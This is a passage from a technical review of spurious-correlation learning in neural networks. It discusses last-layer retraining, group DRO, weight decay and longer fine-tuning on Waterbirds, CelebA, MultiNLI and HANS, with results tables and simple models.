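| 20 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 14% |

In this model too, the cue's contribution rises, peaking at about 0.78, and then falls by a little more than half. The final classifier's weights point almost exactly along the core rule, but it still misclassifies about 86% of minority examples.

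The cosine is misleading here because the inputs vary much more along the cue than in other directions. Each cloud's centre is 4 units from the origin, while the spread within a cloud is only about 0.32 in any one direction, so a small weight along the cue has a large effect on the output. A point gets the minority label when it lies more than 1.28 standard deviations from its cloud's centre in the direction of the other class, but the final classifier predicts that label only beyond about 2.2.

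More training would not correct this, because the weights are almost at their limit by t = 100. Squared error penalizes any output that differs from its target of +1 or −1, and a linear score cannot match the target for every point. Using the cue brings the outputs closer to their targets on average, so the best linear fit includes the cue, even though the core rule alone would classify every point correctly.

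Relative reliance on the cue never stops falling in the two-weight classifier, but here it settles at a fixed level. Much of this difference comes from the loss function. Under squared error, the weights approach a finite limit exponentially fast.

The two models also differ in how the core feature develops. In Jain and colleagues' model, the classifier receives the core feature in linear form, and the component of its weights along the core rule grows at the same rate regardless of the cue component. The classifier learns the cue first only because the cue's inputs are larger. In the XOR network, the hidden neurons must build the core feature, and a strong cue removes most of the gradient they need to do so.

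Jain and colleagues found more phases when the clouds differed in size, variance and labelling rule. In one example, 75% of the points belonged to a cloud with variance 0.1 and the rest to a cloud with variance 0.5. The classifier first did better on the larger, tighter cloud, where the cue predicted labels best, then on the more spread-out one. It finally favoured the larger cloud again, because that cloud had the higher product of share of points and standard deviation (0.24, against 0.18 for the other).

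Similar reversals appeared in small neural networks. In one test, a network with 200 hidden neurons had to detect whether handwritten digits had been rotated, with the digits 0–4 and 5–9 as the two groups. When the groups had different rotation rates, the group with the lower average loss over 100 runs changed twice during training. This supports the prediction that different properties of the data dominate at different times. However, the test compared losses between groups and did not measure the network's reliance on a cue, so it is not evidence that neural networks stop relying on one.

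## Bird and face classifiers: the core feature is learned but the final layer still weighs the cue

An image network that fails on minority photographs may not have learned the core feature, or it may have learned it but given it too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrained only the last layer to find out which.

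### Refitting the final layer

Their method, deep feature reweighting, has five steps.

1. Take a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and apply standard training on Waterbirds or CelebA.
2. Freeze the network and discard its final layer.
3. Build a small balanced set from held-out images, keeping all of the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each other group.
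4. Fit a new final layer to this set by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the weights.

The smallest held-out group has 133 images in Waterbirds and 182 in CelebA, so a balanced set contains only 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues also applied the method to BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the cue is a negation word such as "never", which is common in contradictions.

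The table gives their test accuracies in per cent. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data. The last column shows results for group DRO, a method from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues that trains the whole network to lower the loss on its worst group. This method needs group labels for the training set.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after | Worst group, group DRO |
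|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 69.9 |

### Why the gain points to the final weights

Refitting changes only how the final layer weighs the frozen activations, so it cannot add information about birds to them. In the balanced set the background does not predict the label, so the new layer must use the bird to do well. It correctly classified 92.9% of the worst group on photographs not used in the fit, so the activations must already have contained enough information to identify most birds on the wrong background. The old layer had the same inputs but gave the background too much weight.

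We can roughly estimate how much the final layer relies on the background. Suppose the bird contributes *a* on average to the layer's output, with a standard deviation of 1 between photographs, and the background adds or subtracts *b*. An accuracy of 74.9% on the worst group implies *a* − *b* = 0.67. If refitting removes the background's contribution and leaves the bird's unchanged, 92.9% implies *a* = 1.47. The background's contribution was therefore about 0.80, a relative reliance of 0.54. These values also predict an average accuracy of 97.6% before refitting, close to the measured 98.1%.

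Average accuracy fell after the refit, so the background had been useful. An ideal classifier would not need it, but this network misclassifies some birds when it ignores the background. Using the background often corrects these errors when bird types and backgrounds are paired in the same proportions as in the training data.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks with their original final layers on images of birds against a plain grey background. Removing the cue gives more direct evidence of what the original network uses.

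| Training photographs | Worst group, natural backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced backgrounds (ρ = 0.5) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| ρ = 0.95 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| ρ = 1 | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any minority examples recognised birds well when the background was removed. The score for a photograph was approximately the bird's score plus the background's.

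In the last row, the network trained on grey backgrounds did about as badly on natural backgrounds as the network trained at ρ = 0.95, even though it could not have learned the correlation from its bird photographs. Natural backgrounds may have lowered its accuracy because they were unfamiliar, or it may have kept associations from ImageNet. Some of the errors on minority examples after standard training could have the same causes, so low worst-group accuracy may not be due entirely to a correlation learned from the bird photographs.

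The networks in these tests were pretrained, so they may already have been able to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a smaller network from scratch on images made of two stacked pictures. The top picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the cue, and the bottom one was a harder core feature. At ρ = 0.95 and 0.99, a refitted final layer recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained without the cue. At ρ = 1, the original network got every example in its worst group wrong. Refitting still gave high accuracy when the core feature was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck.

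### What pretraining contributes

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, refit the final layer to compare the activations that different training methods produce. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. After refitting, it was 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively. On all six of their datasets, no method designed to protect minority groups beat standard training by more than one or two points after refitting. Refitting also did not improve the best group DRO networks. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore seems to come from better final-layer weights.

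The choice of network mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, varying the architecture and pretraining. Models with higher average accuracy before the refit also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after it. The best, a large convolutional network called ConvNeXt, reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. The pattern did not hold on a set of chest X-rays where the cue was a drain inserted to treat the disease. Refitting often helped little there, and they suggest that the original final layer already weighed the features correctly.

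They also refitted the final layer of networks that had never trained on the target data. A ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 92.9% after training on Waterbirds. A ConvNeXt pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, which includes many of the same bird species, reached 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. Training on the target data improved every model on CelebA, although a ConvNeXt that had not trained on CelebA still reached 88.3%. Without pretraining, a ResNet-50 did poorly on Waterbirds even after its final layer was refitted, as Qiu and colleagues also found.

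Good accuracy after a refit therefore doesn't show that the original network used the core feature, or that training on the biased data taught it that feature. The ImageNet network had no waterbird classifier until the refit created one. To find out what the original network used, we need tests that don't change its weights, such as the one with grey backgrounds.

The cue also remains decodable. When Izmailov and colleagues refitted the final layer to predict the background in Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was about 91%. Training on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to decode. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode in many of the models, but the large gains from refitting the final layer to predict hair color show that the original layer still gave gender too much weight.

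### How much balance the refit needs

Deep feature reweighting needs group labels to build its balanced set. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested how much of the gain remains without those labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer on held-out data balanced in different ways. Their CivilComments scores use four broad groups, so they are not comparable with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, who used 16 overlapping groups.

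| Refit data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Equal classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Equal groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The group sizes explain much of this pattern. In the Waterbirds held-out set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so even the first row uses data without the training correlation. In CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of the held-out images, and giving the two hair colours equal weight raises their share to 3.0%, so part of the CelebA gain comes from correcting the scarcity of blond people, regardless of gender. In CivilComments, class balancing raises the share of comments that are toxic and mention a demographic group from 6.5% to 29%, slightly more than full group balance would give. MultiNLI already has equal classes, so class balancing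 changes almost nothing.

A few minority examples give much of the improvement. LaBonte and colleagues started from balanced sets and replaced some of the worst-group examples with others of the same class. On average over the four datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group examples gave 67% of the gain over standard training. On CelebA, that quarter is 23 blond men.

They then proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which finds such examples without group labels. Its best version compares the finished network with a copy saved earlier in training and selects the held-out examples on which their predictions differ most. Minority examples make up a larger share of this selection than of the whole held-out set. Fine-tuning the final layer on the selected examples gave 83.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on MultiNLI. SELF needed class labels for less than 3% of the held-out data, but they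 still used a small set with group labels to choose the settings.

Holding out part of the training set also helped. LaBonte and colleagues trained a network on 95% of the data and refitted its final layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes in both stages. On three of the four datasets, this did better than class-balanced training on all the data, by up to 17 percentage points, though they did not determine why.

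Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested two explanations in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. The first begins with neural collapse, in which the activations for all training images of a class shrink towards their average. Majority examples dominate that average, which could bias the final layer. Held-out images do not collapse, so refitting the final layer on them might approach a max-margin solution that ignores the cue. But the collapse either did not happen or came only after the usual length of training, and convergence to the max-margin solution was extremely slow, as it is in the two-weight classifier.

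The second explanation, better group balance, fitted the evidence. When the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set, refitting did not improve on standard training. With better balance, worst-group accuracy rose sharply. Hill and colleagues conclude that methods without group labels succeed mainly by balancing the groups indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, weights each held-out example in proportion to

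exp(−γp),

apart from a correction for class size, where p is the original network's probability for the correct label and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 35 times as much as one with p = 0.99, and minority examples tend to have low p.

The "free lunch" comparison is harder to explain this way, because both versions balanced the classes. Hill and colleagues found that refitting a network trained with a worse form of class balancing can raise its accuracy to that of a network trained with the best form. One likely reason is that a large network can memorise the rare class's training images but has not memorised the held-out ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that refitting on images from the original training set worked less well than refitting on held-out images.

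A new final layer trained at unchanged proportions does no better on the minority than the original, even though it never went through the early phase in which the network relied on the cue. Training on these activations at these proportions makes the final layer weigh the cue again, so the cue's weight in the original layer is not just left over from early training.

### When noisy labels spoil the features

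Refitting assumes that the hidden layers have kept the core feature in usable form. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, studied when this fails. They analysed a linear network with one hidden layer, trained by squared error, in which the label is the core signal plus noise with standard deviation n₁. In training, the cue is the label plus noise with standard deviation n₂. At test time, the cue is only noise. The training loss is lowest when the network gives the core a share

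α = n₂² / (n₁² + n₂²)

of the weight and the cue the rest, so it relies more on whichever is less noisy.

In a network with a single hidden unit, how well refitting the final layer works depends on the noise in the core and the cue. The unit mixes core and cue in the proportions α and 1 − α, and a new final layer can rescale the mixture but not separate it. Suppose the core signal has variance 1 and the noise levels are n₁ = 0.1 for the core and n₂ = 0.3 for the cue. Then α is 0.9, and the best rescaling adds only 0.001 to the lowest possible squared error on test data. If the noise levels are swapped, α is 0.1. Restoring the core signal to full size would then multiply the cue's noise by 9, and even the best rescaling adds 0.45 to the lowest possible error.

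For wider networks, Ye and colleagues prove that when n₁ is smaller than n₂, the test loss after long training and a refit is at most 1 + n₁²/n₂² times the minimum. In the first example, this bound is 1.11 times the minimum. When n₁ is larger, they prove a lower bound that can grow with n₁²/n₂², depending on the network's weights.

To test this on images, they flipped some labels in Waterbirds, where the background disagrees with the bird type in 5% of training images. They compared refits before and after the network had trained on these images, and scored accuracy against the true labels. Training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with no flipped labels, but lowered it with 6% flipped, and lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% flipped. On a version of CelebA with about 6% cue noise, training still helped slightly at 10% label noise, so the switch from helping to hurting did not occur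 where the theory predicts.

Their remedy, Freeze then Train, reserves some of the final activations for the main patterns in the pretrained network's output, which it finds without using labels. It freezes these and trains the rest normally. In Waterbirds with 10% of labels flipped, this gave 92.4% on the worst group after refitting, compared with 87.6% for standard training. Using only the frozen pretrained patterns gave 93.1%, so the benefit in that case came from protecting what the network knew before it saw the noisy labels. (These scores use two groups, defined by background alone, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.)

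With noisy labels, even an ideal classifier would use the cue. Ye and colleagues' results are therefore a warning about real datasets with labelling errors, but they aren't evidence about what happens when the labels are correct.

### The cue in earlier layers

If the problem were entirely in the final layer, the data used to train the hidden layers would not matter. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested this by training different parts of a network on different data. They divided each network into six blocks, from the first convolutional layer (block 0) to the final linear layer (block 5). They trained two copies in parallel on matching batches, one with a predictive cue and one without. The copies shared some blocks, which learned from only one version of the data. The second copy's remaining blocks learned from the other version.

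The researchers used Waterbirds, CelebA and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added a handwritten digit to the CIFAR-10 images as a weak or strong watermark. The runs below used the strong watermark, and the cue matched the label in 127 of every 128 images and was uninformative in the rest. All networks started from ImageNet weights. For ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, training with the cue raised the error on cue-balanced test images from 2.1% to 18.2% on Waterbirds, from 5.9% to 19.4% on CelebA, and from 4.3% to 25.3% on CIFAR-10.

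Tsoy and Konstantinov divided this extra error between the blocks in two ways.

- For encoding of the cue, they trained the early blocks on clean data and the later ones on data with the cue, and measured how much of the extra error disappeared.
- For forgetting of the core feature, they trained the early blocks on data with the cue and the later ones on clean data, and measured how much of the extra error remained.

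The table shows how much each block added to these totals in ResNet-18, as a percentage of the extra error.

| Measure and dataset | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 (final layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, CIFAR-10 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Encoding, Waterbirds | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Encoding, CelebA | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
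| Forgetting, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Forgetting, Waterbirds | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
| Forgetting, CelebA | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

The forgetting figure for the final layer is close to a test of last-layer retraining. On Waterbirds, training only that layer on clean data removed 67% of the extra error, while training the last two blocks removed about 95%. "Forgetting" is a misleading name for the final layer's share, because a final layer trained on clean data could recover that accuracy from the same activations, which means the information was still there but had been given too little weight.

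The encoding figures suggest that the hidden layers are responsible instead. When the hidden layers had trained on clean data, a final layer trained on Waterbirds with the cue caused almost none of the extra error. The final layer learned to depend on the background only when the hidden layers had also trained with the cue. So although correcting the final layer removes most of the extra error, that error comes from both parts together.

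The same broad pattern held in three other architectures. The final layer's share of forgetting ranged from 67% to 88%, and its share of encoding was close to zero except on CelebA, where it reached 17.5% in one network. Where encoding happened depended mainly on the dataset and architecture. For example, networks tended to encode the watermark in earlier blocks than gender.

No single block was responsible for the extra error. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training any one block on clean data removed at most 66% of it, and the six separate effects added up to 144%. Training one block with the cue and the other five without it had effects that added up to only 11% across the six blocks. The blocks compensate for one another, so a block's contribution depends on how the others were trained.

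### Further training on images without the cue

Another possible repair is to keep training on data without the cue. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding a small box whose position indicated the label. In the case shown below, 90% of the training images had a box, always in the position for the correct class, and the other 10% had none. They then fine-tuned the network on 2,500 images without boxes.

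Each network was tested on images with no box, a correct box and a randomly placed box. A fourth test, the cue-conflict test, kept the box but replaced the image behind it. High accuracy on this test means the network relies on the box.

| Further training | No box | Correct box | Random box | Box kept, image replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, medium learning rate | 67.2% | 95.4% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
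| Whole network, small learning rate | 64.7% | 97.9% | 15.3% | 90.7% |
| Final layer only | 59.3% | 70.7% | 24.6% | 40.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 67.9% | 72.5% | 68.1% | 13.1% |

After fine-tuning with the small learning rate, the network correctly classified 64.7% of the images without a box, but it still followed the box in 90.7% of the conflict tests, a reliance that can't be seen from the first column alone.

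The two-weight classifier suggests why this happens. The gradient on the cue weight is proportional to the cue input, so the weight does not change when the cue is absent. Balanced data lowers the weight because the cue is present and often wrong. This also helps explain why refitting the final layer worked much better for Kirichenko and colleagues, whose balanced sets contained many birds on the wrong background. The refit here used only images without boxes, and the box still affected the output. This suggests that some of the final activations responded to both the box and the object, so image networks may not separate cue and core neurons as cleanly as the parity networks did.

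Lubana and colleagues describe the failure in terms of linear mode connectivity. Two trained networks are linearly connected if, at every point on the straight line between their weights, the loss is no higher than interpolating between their two losses would predict. With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original and responded to the box in much the same way. With a large learning rate, it lost this connection and largely stopped responding to the box. The connection was also lost when every original training image had a box, because the original network had learned nothing useful about the objects and fine-tuning had to build new features.

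Their own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, forces such a break by adding a penalty that raises the loss on the original data along the line between the old and new weights. A second penalty brings each class's average activations on images with and without the cue closer together. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the box's influence to near chance (last row). It was less successful on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When 90% of the original training images contained a cue, the network still followed the cue in 46.0% of conflict tests.

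## Longer training and weight decay on image and sentence classifiers

In the two-weight classifier, relative reliance on the cue falls slowly as training continues, and weight decay stops this decline early. Sagawa and colleagues varied training length and weight decay across three settings, fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 on photographs from Waterbirds and CelebA.

- Ordinary regularisation used λ = 0.0001, with 300 passes through Waterbirds or 50 through CelebA.
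- Strong weight decay used λ = 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA.
- Early stopping kept the ordinary settings but ended training after one pass.

They ran each setting with standard training and with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. Group DRO multiplies each group's gradients by a weight, which it raises when that group's loss is high. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

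| Dataset and setting | Standard training, training images | Standard training, test images | Group DRO, training images | Group DRO, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong weight decay | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, ordinary | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong weight decay | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
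| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |

With standard training, networks did much better on the worst group after the full run than after a single pass, a change in the direction the two-weight classifier predicts. But part of this gain may be unrelated to the cue. Only 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, and only 15% of the CelebA ones show blond people, so after one pass a network may still favour the more common class whatever the background or gender.

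Longer training had the opposite effect on group DRO, and on CelebA the two methods ended at the same 41.1%. By then both networks had fitted nearly every training image, so every group's loss was close to zero and minimising the highest loss was little different from minimising the average. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly at this stage, although group DRO kept a 17-point lead on Waterbirds.

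### Why strong weight decay helps group DRO

Strong weight decay stopped both methods from fitting the training set perfectly and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group. With standard training on CelebA, that gap shrank from 59 points to 3. A network that cannot memorise its rare training examples is about as accurate on new rare examples, so its test accuracy depends on which training examples it gets right.

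Standard training leaves rare examples misclassified because they contribute little to the average loss. If the worst group in Waterbirds was waterbirds on land, a training accuracy of 35.7% means that the network misclassified 36 of the group's 56 images. Those 36 images make up less than 1% of the training set. Group DRO minimises the worst group's loss, so these errors count heavily even though they are few.

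The two-weight classifier shows the same contrast. Under standard training, stronger weight decay increases its reliance on the cue relative to the core feature. If training instead minimises the higher of the two group losses, the best cue weight is zero at every decay strength λ, because any other value lowers one group's margin and increases the penalty.

The comparison between weak and strong decay is less controlled than the one between short and long training, because Sagawa and colleagues also lowered the learning rate when they used strong decay, a hundredfold on Waterbirds and tenfold on CelebA. They did this to keep training stable. Most layers of a ResNet-50 are followed by batch normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard spread. Shrinking the weights before batch normalisation therefore leaves the output almost unchanged but makes each later gradient step larger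 relative to those weights.

Even with strong decay, group DRO generalised unevenly. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, but 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the smaller group's original loss has to be about 0.23 lower for the adjusted losses to be equal. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, while average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about 3 points.

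Sampling every group equally often is a simpler way to protect rare groups. With weight decay and stopping time chosen on validation data, it gave 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, far above standard training and somewhat below group DRO. On MultiNLI, it gave 64.8%, slightly worse than standard training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling can overemphasise a group, which Sagawa and colleagues think happened on MultiNLI, whereas group DRO adjusts its weights as the losses change.

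### Effects on the features and on the output

After each run, Izmailov and colleagues refitted the final layer on balanced data to find out whether such changes come from the hidden layers or the final layer.

Training length had little effect on the hidden layers. On every dataset tested, worst-group accuracy after refitting came close to its best within five passes of standard training. More passes neither helped nor hurt it, even where they lowered the original network's accuracy.

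The difference is clearer in runs that sampled every group equally often. The table gives worst-group accuracy at the end of training and when worst-group validation accuracy was highest.

| Dataset and stopping point | Original final layer | Refitted final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, end of training | 67.7% | 91.3% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 77.4% | 90.7% |
| CelebA, end of training | 49.1% | 85.4% |
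| CelebA, early stopping | 83.7% | 89.8% |

On CelebA, stopping early gained 35 points with the original final layer and about 4 after refitting it, so most of the damage from longer training was in the output weights. In these runs, each group's influence was balanced at the start, but that balance was lost as the network fitted the training images. This also explains why longer training can help standard training but harm a method that protects minority groups, because in both cases the network moves towards having memorised its exceptions.

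Izmailov and colleagues then varied weight decay in standard training between 0 and 0.01. On CelebA, the network trained without decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best setting, but after refitting it had the highest. On Waterbirds, some decay also helped the original network, but after refitting, the network trained without decay was nearly the best. Weight decay seemed necessary for learning good features on only one of the four image datasets, a set of satellite photographs.

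Izmailov and colleagues take this to mean that stronger decay makes the final layer rely less on the cue. This seems to contradict what Sagawa and colleagues found, but the two papers cover different ranges of decay. The strongest decay that Izmailov and colleagues used on images was a tenth of Sagawa and colleagues' strong setting for CelebA and a hundredth of their strong setting for Waterbirds. Moderate decay may limit memorisation without preventing the network from using the core feature, while strong decay may limit both.

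Izmailov and colleagues tested a wider range of weight decay on MultiNLI, which shows where the harm begins. They fine-tuned BERT for five passes, then refitted the final layer once to predict the label and once to predict the cue, a negation word. The last three rows are worst-group accuracies.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, original network | 82.3% | 81.4% | 74.5% | 63.5% |
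| Worst group, original network | 66.1% | 63.2% | 43.0% | 23.4% |
| Worst group, refitted to predict the label | 73.8% | 74.6% | 66.0% | 39.9% |
| Worst group, refitted to predict the cue | 83.6% | 90.1% | 94.4% | 66.0% |

At λ = 1, the hidden layers encoded the core feature as well as before, but the original network did slightly worse on the worst group. At λ = 3, the core feature was harder to decode than before, and the spurious cue was easier to decode.

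These coefficients are much larger than the ones for images, but the learning rate was only 0.00001, and at each step the optimiser shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ. Over the whole run, with the learning rate falling steadily to zero, decay alone would reduce the weights to about 72% of their starting size at λ = 1, 38% at λ = 3 and 4% at λ = 10. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode a great deal about language, and strong decay erodes that knowledge because it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values. The ability to detect a single-word cue can survive more of this erosion than the ability to interpret two sentences.

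Izmailov and colleagues also tested data augmentation, which alters training images at random. On Waterbirds, random erasing, which covers a block of each image in grey, lowered worst-group accuracy after refitting. They suspect that the block is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background, which leaves the network with only the cue. The background was slightly easier to decode after random erasing (91.8%) than without augmentation (91.4%), but the difference is within the variation between runs.

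### Sentence pairs and word overlap

Each example in MultiNLI (MNLI) is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. A classifier must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. When the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, the premise usually entails it, so word overlap is a spurious cue in this dataset, alongside negation.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to detect reliance on overlap. It covers three heuristics, each a rule for predicting entailment:

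- lexical overlap, when all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise;
- subsequence, when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise;
- constituent, when the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" contains the words "the manager saw the tourists", but the actors, not the manager, saw them. Half of the HANS pairs are entailments, so a classifier that relies only on word overlap scores 50%. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT did very poorly after training on MNLI.

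In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned pre-trained language models for 20 passes instead of the usual three or four. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs levelled off after about three passes, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. The table compares an earlier BERT result with results from the longer runs, for which Tu and colleagues selected models by accuracy on ordinary pairs. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text.

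| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base, earlier result | 84.0% | 53.8% |
| BERT base, longer fine-tuning | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT large, longer fine-tuning | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa base, longer fine-tuning | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa large, longer fine-tuning | 89.1% | 77.1% |

The models still rely a lot on overlap after these gains. If a model accepts all the real entailments, it rejects only a quarter of the false ones at a score of 62.5% and just over half at 77.1%. A rising score also doesn't show that overlap contributes less to the output, since the core feature may outweigh it in more cases.

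Tu and colleagues traced the improvement to a few minority examples. Of the 393,000 training pairs in MNLI, 727 are not entailments even though every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The network learned such pairs slowly. For non-entailments with at least 80% word overlap, training loss took more than 15 passes through the data to approach zero. Accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind levelled off around the tenth pass, compared with the fifth for all held-out pairs. Stopping when average accuracy levels off is therefore too early for the minority pairs.

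To check that these examples were responsible, they removed non-entailments from the training set, starting with those with the highest overlap. After they removed about 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. The models also improved most on the kind of exception that was most common in training. About 85% of the 727 pairs belong to the lexical-overlap category, where BERT base scored 75.8%, compared with 59.1% for constituents and 52.7% for subsequences.

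Longer training helps less when the exceptions are harder to learn from. Tu and colleagues repeated the study on question pairs from the website Quora, where models must recognise paraphrases and the cue is that both questions contain the same words. The training set has 247 exceptions, which are pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning. On a test set of such pairs, BERT base scored 36.1% after longer fine-tuning, compared with 33.5% in earlier work. When they trained models directly on about 12,000 examples in the style of the test set, accuracy rose slowly towards 90%, whereas the same number of HANS examples quickly brought every model to 100%.

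Training on related datasets at the same time raised the Quora test score to 45.9%. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 minority pairs from the Quora training data, the score fell back to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. The extra data seems to have helped the model learn from the exceptions in the original dataset, and it helped little when those exceptions were removed.

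Longer training did not reduce errors from the negation cue. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI with standard training, worst-group accuracy on held-out pairs was 66.0% after 3 passes and 65.7% after 20. On the training pairs, it rose from 78.6% to 99.9%. The network fitted thousands of exceptions without getting better at new ones, which suggests that it memorised them. For word overlap, in the same kind of model and on the same task, fitting the exceptions did improve accuracy on held-out pairs.

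BERT and RoBERTa have at most a few hundred million parameters, and both research groups fine-tuned them for a single task. The resulting training curves are weak evidence about much larger language models that people use without such fine-tuning.

### A proposed law for when weight decay removes a cue

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, an unreviewed preprint, claim that weight decay makes networks abandon a cue after a predictable delay. They assume that a network can fit its training data in two ways, with a "shortcut" solution or with one based on the core feature, and that the shortcut needs larger weights. Training finds the shortcut first, and weight decay then shrinks the weights until the network switches to the core solution. The proposed delay, up to a constant factor, is

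T ≈ (1/γ) · ln(V_cue / V_core),

where V_cue and V_core are the squared norms of the two solutions. For plain gradient descent, γ is the learning rate times λ. The logarithm appears because decay removes a fixed fraction of the weights at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001, λ = 0.1 and a threefold difference in squared norm, the delay would be around 11,000 steps, or 56 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 256.

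The theory predicts that the network keeps relying on the cue under weak weight decay, switches to the core feature under intermediate decay, and fails to learn properly under strong decay. Truong and Truong tested this mainly on CIFAR-10 images with coloured borders that matched the class in 95% of training images. The table gives percentage accuracy, measured on images without borders for CIFAR-10 and on the worst group for the other datasets.

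| Dataset and network | Weak decay | Intermediate decay | Strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 58–69 | 55–58 | 26–44 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 without normalisation | 60.0 | 69.8 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with batch normalisation | 73.9 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| CelebA, small convolutional network | 89.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| Waterbirds, small convolutional network | 7–9 | 7–9 | 7–9 |

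In the small network on CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest under weak decay, where the cue should persist according to the theory. However, Truong and Truong write in one of the preprint's captions that accuracy peaks at about 58% in the intermediate range. The theory also predicts that the delay should be proportional to 1/λ, but they found a correlation of −0.43 and report this prediction as a failure.

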